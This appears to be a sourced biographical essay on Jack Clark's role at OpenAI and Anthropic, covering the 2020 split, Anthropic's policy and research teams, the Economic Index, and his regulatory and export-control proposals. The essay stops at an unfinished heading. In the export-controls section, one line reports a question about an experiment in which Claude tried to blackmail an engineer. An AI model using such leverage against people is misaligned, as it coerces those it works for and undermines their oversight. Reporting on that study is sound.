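# Jack Clark as co-founder of Anthropic and head of its policy work

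## From OpenAI's policy director to Anthropic co-founder

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, and led its policy work until March 2026. He came to AI through journalism, covering technology for The Register, a British news site, and then for Bloomberg. In 2016 he started Import AI, a newsletter that explains new research papers and discusses what they might mean for governments and the public. The same year he joined OpenAI, where he worked on strategy and communications before becoming policy director. In December 2020 he and six colleagues resigned, and a few months later they introduced Anthropic as a company devoted to AI safety.

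Anthropic has since presented itself to customers and governments as more careful than OpenAI, so the reasons for that resignation matter outside the two companies. Clark has given his reasons, and reporters have later published several accounts that complicate them.

### Policy work at OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It aimed to build, for everyone's benefit, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Elon Musk, its main early backer, left in early 2018, and the laboratory needed other funding. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI's policy director spoke for the company to governments, organised research on misuse, and advised on who should get its models and when. Two cases, one public and one private, show Clark doing the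 last of these.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues any text a user gives it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but OpenAI at first published only a small version with 124 million. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. This staged release was meant to let OpenAI watch for misuse before giving wider access. Between the steps, outside universities tested how far readers believed the output and how easily extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Clark co-wrote the report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*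 (2019), with Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and others.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it is hard to tell whether the precaution had worked or the model was too weak to be worth abusing. Some machine-learning researchers had accused OpenAI from the start of exaggerating the danger of a modest advance. The habit of treating publication as a decision about risk did last.

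OpenAI faced a different form of that decision in 2020 with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor and which the company did not publish at all. Customers used the model over the internet, at first in a private test, and OpenAI had to decide whom to admit. The journalist Kevin Roose reports one dispute about access in his book *The AGI Chronicles*, which The Atlantic excerpted in September 2026. According to 龙's Chinese-language summary of the excerpt, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and proposed letting him into the test, but Clark blocked the idea. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award.

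The story rests on Roose's reporting alone, though that reporting is extensive. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of the excerpt, it draws on more than 150 interviews, along with internal emails and chat logs. If the story is right, Clark had enough standing to stop the chief executive on at least one question of access. This is also the only reported clash of that period in which Clark is the main opponent.

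### The departure

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, led the group that left. His teams had built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of AI, his sister Daniela had been building the safety and policy teams. That would have made her a close colleague of Clark's.

龙, relaying Roose's account, writes that Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who led OpenAI's research on how models improve with size, suggested leaving with the safety-minded people to start a company. In 2020 Amodei gathered the seven founders. They set up a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. 量子位 adds that they used it to discuss which researchers to bring, where to raise money, how many graphics chips they would need and what to call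 the company.

At the same time, Amodei was negotiating to stay. According to Roose, he asked Altman for concessions, including a safety team veto over new products, and expected him to refuse. In a March 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin report that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

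After the talks failed, the group hired lawyers and began to settle terms, with Daniela Amodei leading the negotiations for those leaving. They called this stage "the Divorce". Under the agreement Roose describes, the departing group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks but then had to stop for a year, and could take some internal research documents. Both sides promised not to disparage each other in public.

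Altman opened an all-staff video call in December 2020 with research news, then handed over to Amodei, who said that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Staff posted shocked emoji in the chat and asked who would now train GPT-4. Clark typed "I love you all". OpenAI then removed the group from the call, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops remotely. A few hours later they held their first meeting as a company. They had no computers, chips or data, and had not settled on a name, though "Sparrow Systems" was an early candidate.

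The public statements about the departure were polite. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion thread from those weeks, reproduces the company's announcement, in which Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI added that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. In a short item in *Import AI 230*, published on January 4, 2021, Clark told his readers, "I've moved on from OpenAI to work on something new with some colleagues." He said it would be a while before he had much to add, and that he would continue to research how to assess AI systems, work on policy with a range of organisations, and co-chair the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly report on AI.

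Clark gave no reasons, perhaps because of the promise not to disparage. Given that promise, the courtesy both sides showed that winter is weak evidence of what they thought of each other.

### The company and its founders

Anthropic became publicly known on May 28, 2021, when it announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded research on AI risk. In the headline of its announcement, listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘Anthropic’ directory*, the company promised "More Reliable, General AI Systems". Dario Amodei became chief executive and Daniela Amodei president.

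Counts of the founders differ. The usual seven are the two Amodeis, Clark, Kaplan, Tom Brown (first author of the GPT-3 paper), Sam McCandlish (who worked with Kaplan on scaling) and Chris Olah (known for research into what happens inside neural networks). Roose's account of the call and 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, a report on Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, also give seven. Benjamin Mann, another GPT-3 researcher, also uses the title of co-founder, which makes eight. Hagey and Jin write of the Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees", which includes early staff. Commenters in the LessWrong thread name several of them, including Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, and say Joseph left in January and Askell in February. Those dates would fit the recruiting window in the separation agreement.

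The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. This form suited the founders. They needed investors, because training large models costs more than donors usually give, but they had just left OpenAI, whose turn towards commerce troubled them.

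A memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI comes closest to explaining the choice. According to Hagey and Jin, he divided AI companies into two types. He called OpenAI a "market" company, one that expects to improve the world by building and selling products, up to and including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and addresses the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal mix was three parts public good to one part market.

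A public benefit corporation does not have to follow any such ratio. Delaware law requires the directors to balance the interests but lets them decide how, and only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue them over the result. The form no longer sets Anthropic apart, since OpenAI turned its own commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with "a unique governance structure" but judges its safety culture inadequate.

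Anthropic has outgrown its founders' plans. Amodei's founding vision in 2021, according to Roose, was of a research laboratory of about 50 people, with AGI costing around $10 billion to build. Anthropic's market value was about $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the Nasdaq, November 19, 2026, and 钛媒体 put each of the seven founders' holdings at more than $20 billion. Clark now has a very large financial interest in how people remember 2020, including when he gives his own recollections of that year.

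### Why they left

Clark has since explained the decision by saying that he and the Amodeis kept taking the same side in internal disputes, and that staying would have meant spending half their time arguing. His explanation is plausible and he accuses nobody, but it leaves open what the disputes were about. Reporting suggests they concerned safety, the honesty of OpenAI's leaders, and competition for power and credit.

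The disagreement over safety was real, but it was not a quarrel between people who wanted to build large models and people who did not. Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible and hold back their release. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for smaller steps. His group differed from the leadership over what should happen to a model after training: who could use it, how soon, and who could say no. Clark's work on GPT-2 and his objection to West fall squarely in that territory. (His later argument that a safety-minded company should itself build models at the frontier has its roots here too.)

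The sharpest dispute of this kind came in 2017, over a proposal known inside OpenAI as the "Countries Plan". Roose, citing five people with knowledge of it, writes that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, considered raising money by auctioning rights to future AGI to governments. They reasoned that states would seize the technology sooner or later, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. Amodei wrote to them that December that the plan would feed an arms race, could lead to human rights abuses and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Hagey and Jin give a similar account, but in theirs the plan began when an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a talk on international coordination, and Brockman saw it as a way to raise money. They write that the intended buyers were the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China, and that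 Amodei considered this close to treason.

OpenAI disputes the central point. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since 量子位 describes a plan that began as an international alliance to share the benefits and risks of AGI and shifted towards states paying for priority access. Two separate investigations report that executives discussed payment by governments and that Amodei objected at the time.

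Distrust of Altman grew out of smaller matters, which Amodei recorded in notes. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers and received one. He later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Another grievance concerned the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI and help it instead. Amodei wanted to be sure that Microsoft, as an investor, could not block such a merger. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei concluded that Altman had conceded the point, or had never raised it, and had then lied. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which also reports that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included this clause.

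Most of these stories come from Amodei's side, but one does not depend on his word. Hagey and Jin report that in 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and that Amodei then learned Altman had told the two men they could dismiss him. According to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, all three parties to the second promise confirm it. Altman disputes the magazine's account of the deal, saying he became chief executive only because others asked him to. Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic". Whatever the motive, anyone who had received the first promise had grounds to feel misled by the second. When Amodei spoke about the split in June 2026, he stressed the loss of trust in Altman.

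Hagey and Jin also document the rivalry at length. Dario Amodei thought Altman played down his contribution, and he resented Brockman for discussing the company's charter on a podcast after doing less of the work on it. He was also angry that he had been left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project, and at one staff meeting Dario cited the wishes of its lead researcher, Alec Radford, who was mortified. Altman once called the siblings into a room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and Daniela fetched the executive he had named as his source. When the executive knew nothing about it, Altman denied having said so. In March 2020 Altman had the executives review one another, and Brockman wrote that Daniela used bureaucratic process to get her way.

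Concerns about safety and struggles over power are hard to separate here. A veto over product launches is a safety measure, but it also gives a lot of power to the people asking for it. The same is true of Amodei's demand to report directly to the board. Former colleagues told Roose that Amodei would settle arguments by declaring a course morally right on safety grounds, which infuriated the other teams. Some OpenAI employees privately describe the siblings as power-hungry and hypocritical. Amodei has called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's Slack, and Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that Anthropic staff joke about his fixation on Altman.

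Little of the personal material involves Clark, and Hagey and Jin never mention him. The feuds they describe were between the Amodeis, Brockman and Altman, and they explain Dario Amodei's exit much better than Clark's, since Clark had no known quarrel over credit. The reporting does connect Clark to an argument about access to a powerful model, which he won, under a chief executive whose judgment on the matter he had reason to doubt. That fits his own account of the constant arguing and makes safety and distrust likelier motives for him than rivalry, though this is an inference from one episode.

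## How Anthropic's policy team was built and what it did

At OpenAI, Clark had organised studies of how people might misuse GPT-2, and he built Anthropic's policy work around similar research. His staff measured what the company's models could do, or what customers did with them, then published the results and took them to officials. Anthropic added lobbyists later. In March 2026 it separated the research from the dealings with governments, putting Clark in charge of the first and Sarah Heck in charge of the second.

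### Researchers first, lobbyists later

Anthropic took two years to release its first commercial model, and its policy work during that time was mostly research. Clark's main partner was Deep Ganguli, who came from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Ganguli built the Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI models affect the people who use them. In 2022 he and Clark published a study in which paid testers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. Michael Sellitto, from the same Stanford institute, worked on security and foreign policy. The company later set up the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and put it under Clark.

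Anthropic began lobbying in Washington in 2023 through outside firms and registered its own lobbyists in March 2024. Its first in-house lobbyist was Rachel Appleton, a former Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Mary Croghan, a former Republican congressional staffer, joined later. The company also chose outside firms connected to both parties. Republican lobbyists founded two of them, and two others have Democratic ties.

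The senior post was harder to fill. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had hired several former Biden staffers that year, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI. In June, Anthropic was close to giving its top government relations job to a Republican, but after more internal discussion it promoted Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration, instead. Clark said that another hire, reporting to Heck, would be the company's main contact in Washington, but he would not say which party that person came from.

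By the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic had seven registered lobbyists, three of them new. Their earlier employers include the Democratic senator Patty Murray and the former Republican congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, according to Legilist, a database of lobbying disclosures.

The size of the whole policy team is less clear. Anthropic said the team tripled in 2025, according to Hayden Field's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* (The Verge, March 2026). But Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026), from the same week, describes the tripling as still under way. Neither article gives a headcount.

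Spending is easier to follow, because companies that lobby the federal government must report it every quarter.

| Period | Anthropic's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $210,000 |
| 2024 | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $3.13 million |
| First half of 2026 | over $3.5 million |

The first figure comes from the Washington Examiner, the next two are sums of the quarterly reports on Legilist, and the last is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Examiner's total up to the end of 2025 is higher, at just over $5.1 million, but it probably counts some money twice, since a company's reported total must already include what it pays outside firms. None of these figures includes state lobbying or the pay of staff who write policy papers, so the team's full budget is unknown.

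Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Meta $5.99 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

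Anthropic also spends less on lobbying than on its other political activity. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). The gift was nearly five times what it had spent on federal lobbying up to the end of 2025. In April it set up a political action committee, which gives employees' voluntary contributions to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

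### The Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, is a good example of how the team turned measurement into policy material. Researchers and policy staff worked on it together from the start. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), has Ganguli, Heck and Clark among its authors. The acknowledgements in the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), include all three, along with Sellitto.

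Handa and colleagues counted what people were already asking Claude to do, whereas economists had mostly tried to predict AI's effect on work by rating which job tasks a machine might be able to do. The main analysis used one million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, all from users of the free and Pro versions.

They sorted the conversations with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Its nearly 20,000 task descriptions were too many for a model to choose from at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses Claude to analyse conversations in bulk, started from a broad group of tasks and moved to narrower ones until it reached the best single match. Each task belongs to an occupation, such as computer network architect, and each occupation to a wider category, such as computer and mathematical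 work, so the researchers could add up the conversations at each level. They left out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts to protect privacy.

Computer and mathematical work made up 37.2% of the conversations. Arts, design and media came second with 10.3%, and jobs involving physical labour barely appeared. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% did in three quarters or more. Physical therapists were at the 25% mark. Claude helped them with research and patient education, but not with hands-on treatment.

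The researchers also classed 43% of use as automation, where a user hands over a task with little further involvement, and 57% as augmentation, where the user learns from Claude or works on a draft with it.

The paper is a good guide to which kinds of work people bring to Claude, but weak evidence of how many workers in a given occupation use it. A task counted as showing AI use if it appeared in as few as 15 conversations out of a million. Handa and colleagues also point out that matching a conversation to an occupation does not establish the user's job, since someone asking a dietitian's question may only be planning their own meals.

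In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added measures of the user's and Claude's skills, the difficulty of the task, Claude's autonomy and success, and whether the use was for work, study or personal purposes. In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling, classified what each conversation produced and, for the first time, linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users.

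By then many people were giving Claude whole tasks. When someone wrote a blog post or article with Claude in the ordinary chat product or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, the median conversation had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, which can work alone for hours, the median session for the same kind of writing had one human prompt.

In the survey, more than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic concedes that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more, and that the sample is unlike the general workforce. In the sample, 12% were women and about 30% had computing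 or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers who have such jobs.

The March 2026 edition of the Index describes it as a way to give researchers and policymakers "adequate time to prepare" (Anthropic, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists also contacted Congress and the White House about AI's effects on workers, a bill for an Economy of the Future Commission, and budget matters at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Lobbying reports list only topics, so it is not known whether the lobbyists used Index figures. It is hard to point to a government decision that the Index has changed.

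The larger weakness is that Anthropic is studying its own product with records that only it holds. Claude both takes part in the conversations and labels them. Handa and colleagues had people check some of the labels, but outsiders cannot repeat that check without the transcripts. The first paper also left out business customers, whose use matters a great deal for employment, and chat logs don't show what users did with the answers.

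Anthropic publishes summary data with the reports, and its *Societal Impacts* page now offers a dataset for independent research. Outsiders can use these to reanalyze the company's numbers and test some of its conclusions, though Anthropic still decides what to release. Data from a government statistics office or a rival company could provide a better check. Until then, the Index is more reliable on broad patterns, such as the dominance of software work, than on claims that help sell Claude, such as the optimism of heavy users.

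### Clark's advisory posts

Clark also had access to officials through bodies outside the company. According to *About*, the biography on his website, he worked on Stanford's AI Index, which is unrelated to Anthropic's index, from 2017 to 2024, and served on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, from 2021 to 2024. He also mentions working groups at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

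He was also a non-resident fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which used that title in its notice of his 2019 testimony to the House Science Committee. He was working for OpenAI when he testified. In 2026 he joined the AI for Good commission of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

Much of this work resembled what his team did at Anthropic, which was to collect figures on a fast-moving technology and explain them to policymakers. It also put him in an awkward position, because for part of his time on the national committee, Clark advised the government on AI while running the policy team of a company that was paying to lobby it. Governments appoint people from industry to such committees because they know the technology, and Clark's employer was publicly known. Still, officials who met him as an independent-sounding expert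 were dealing with a co-founder who had a stake in the outcome.

### The March 2026 split

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic announced that Clark would become Head of Public Benefit and lead a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, which combined the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research. Heck moved from Head of External Affairs to Head of Public Policy and, according to Axios, reports to Daniela Amodei. She had earlier run entrepreneurship programmes at the payments company Stripe and worked on the White House National Security Council. Anthropic also said it would open its first Washington office that spring.

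The Institute started with about 30 people, a figure that The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* also gives. Three of them were new to the company. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research to model training. Clark told Field he expected the staff to double every year.

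The announcement came days after Anthropic sued the government over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, but Clark said he had been considering such a move since November. He had spent more time on legislation in 2025, and less on AI research and development, than he wanted.

The change separated advocacy from research, at least on the organisation chart. Heck's team drafts the company's policy proposals and argues for them, while Clark's team studies the technology and publishes its findings. Researchers have less reason to skew their results when their manager isn't also trying to win votes in Congress.

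The Institute nevertheless remains part of Anthropic and depends on it for money and computing power. Clark told Field that the company allocates computing power week by week, outside the main training of new models, and has set no fixed share aside for the Institute. When asked about findings that might embarrass Anthropic, he pointed to the founders' shared belief in disclosure and the company's status as a public benefit corporation. He said the company regards safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center", because customers pay for trust. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to fund the work, but less of one to publish results that would drive customers away.

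Clark still had the title in September 2026, when NPR covered his views in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). By then his teams had published a good deal, most visibly on economics. A study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users hoped for and feared from AI came out a week after the launch, though the interviews dated from December 2025.

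Korinek and colleagues later modelled the US economy of 2030 in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In their model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. If growth is faster than any in history, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects.

Two autumn studies looked at what employers were already doing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, AI agents that staff worked with interactively logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economics team conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

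Both results are awkward for a company that wants the public to welcome its products, and publishing them is to the Institute's credit. But they test its candour only mildly, because evidence that firms using Claude need fewer new recruits is also evidence that Claude can do the work.

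## The rules Clark asked governments to adopt

Most of Clark's policy proposals rest on the idea that governments cannot regulate AI well until they can measure what it does. He set this out in detail in 2021, soon after co-founding Anthropic, and presented it to the United Nations Security Council two years later. As head of policy, he also had to respond to other people's bills, where Anthropic sometimes asked for less than his own proposals implied.

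### Measuring AI before regulating it

Clark wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge. They pointed out that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, although research laboratories had been developing both for years. They wanted governments to track AI as steadily as they already track inflation and road traffic.

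Government teams would test products already on the market. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial facial recognition worked less well for some genders and skin types. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, tested more than a hundred such systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products. The teams would also follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests and estimating the computing power behind new results. Officials could treat a sharp rise in computing power as a warning that a company was about to have a much more capable language model.

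Officials would choose what to measure and keep the data, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work. They would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy. That made the plan easier for companies to accept, but it left out models that developers use internally before release.

No test result would trigger a penalty by itself. Governments could use the results to publish rankings, decide which research to fund, check whether products complied with existing law, or start work on rules before a product arrived. Whittlestone and Clark saw that a measurement office might produce figures no policymaker needed, so they recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question.

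One pilot they suggested would track the use of AI for particular economic tasks. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement that served their own commercial interests. Anthropic's Economic Index now does much of what that pilot would have done, using data the company controls, so Clark's own department has partly borne out his prediction.

On July 18, 2023, Clark briefed the UN Security Council alongside Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the official record, *Artificial intelligence* (UN Security Council, 2023). He later published his remarks as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023). He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies could make and sell ever more cheaply, gaining political influence as they did. "We cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors,"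 he said. There were no agreed standards for testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, so companies knew far more about them than governments did. Clark said regulation should begin by closing that gap, or the world would risk regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself and burden its rivals.

Clark warned the UN Security Council about companies like his own, which is unusual for a corporate head of policy. He asked it to invest in testing but proposed no binding limit on any company.

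Anthropic's requests in Washington that year were more specific. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* recommended $15 million more a year for NIST's AI work. *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* asked the government to require external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, before the release of any advanced system.

### How third-party testing would work

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) described a fuller scheme. A developer would first run quick automated tests covering many dangers. These would err towards false alarms, since missing a danger is worse than making an unnecessary check. If a test flagged a possible danger, experts would spend longer trying to elicit the dangerous behaviour from the model.

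Private firms could do some of this testing, much as accountants audit company books, and so could universities. Government agencies would handle the few tests that need classified knowledge, such as testing whether a model makes it much faster to build a biological weapon. A worrying result would not necessarily keep a model off the market. The developer might remove the ability, offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked, or alert the relevant agencies.

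Anthropic expected some form of testing to become a legal requirement for wide release, but only for the largest models. It wanted the law to mandate a small set of tests after a period of practice runs. It conceded that accurate but expensive tests would favour rich companies, and that, as a seller of closed models, it was not impartial about rules for openly released ones. It did not propose a pass mark, so it is hard to tell how much the scheme would constrain anyone.

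Clark had already worked on the question of who should do the testing. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a revision of a proposal first posted in 2019, describes two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and if industry bodies write them instead, voters cannot remove the people making the value judgments. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Clark propose that governments set the required outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, then license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could shop around for favourable credit ratings before 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on governments to audit the regulators against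 the outcomes, but this requires a capacity for measurement that Clark says governments lack.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Anthropic had to take a position on a bill, California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan and test for catastrophic risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that they would also have to be able to turn off models they controlled. Amendments added third-party audits from 2028, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

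In a letter signed by Hank Dempsey, its state policy lead, Anthropic told the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23, 2024, that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules linking its models' capabilities to required safeguards, had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it. Anthropic therefore wanted the state to make developers publish a plan and tell the truth about it, but let them decide what it contained. It also proposed that if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer should share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

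| In the bill in July 2024 | What Anthropic asked for | In the bill in August |
|---|---|---|
| State could sue over inadequate safety plans before any harm | Only for missing or false plans, or imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| A new Frontier Model Division to issue guidance | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
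| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 15 days | Unchanged |
| Cloud companies must identify large customers | Delete | Unchanged |
| Broad protection for whistleblowers | Limit to false statements and breaches of the plan | Unchanged |

The last column follows a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that Amodei signed for Anthropic on August 21. He wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He listed three things any such law needed: openness about safety practices, incentives to make those practices work, and as little collateral damage as possible. He suggested private regulators as one possible incentive and linked to Hadfield and Clark's paper. Clark's public comment was warmer, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes him calling SB 1047 "a promising first step".

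Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

### The state-law ban and SB 53

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times that June, calling it too blunt, and asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many state officials from both parties had also fought it, so Anthropic can claim little credit for its removal. That December the Trump administration used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

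Wiener had meanwhile written a lighter bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments replaced public risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries for the state. Newsom signed the bill that month.

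SB 53, the one safety law that Anthropic helped to pass, closely resembles what the company had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day period. But in his August letter Amodei had also warned that transparency alone would leave companies free to publish weak plans and face only public disapproval, and he wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability. SB 53 contains no new liability for catastrophes and no compulsory third-party testing, so it omits the central element of Clark's programme.

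### Export controls

Clark and Anthropic have supported export controls that limit US sales of advanced AI chips to China more clearly than any other measure. Clark testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, 2025. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. Before the hearing, he discussed China's advantage in electricity supply with Semafor, which published the interview as *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025).

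Clark supported the chip controls. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, urged Congress to pass two bills, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). One would require restricted chips to include a way to verify their location. The other would stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips through cloud providers.

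Committee members also brought up losing control of AI. Mowshowitz's account, *Congress Asks Better Questions*, describes the senior Democrat playing a clip from *The Matrix* and a Republican asking Clark about an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer.

The government moved the other way on chips. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but reversed itself in July, according to former national security official David Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200. Anthropic kept arguing for strict controls, and another of its officials, Tarun Chhabra, asked Congress for them that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

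In June 2026 the administration used the same powers against Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models through export controls. House members from both parties demanded an explanation, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

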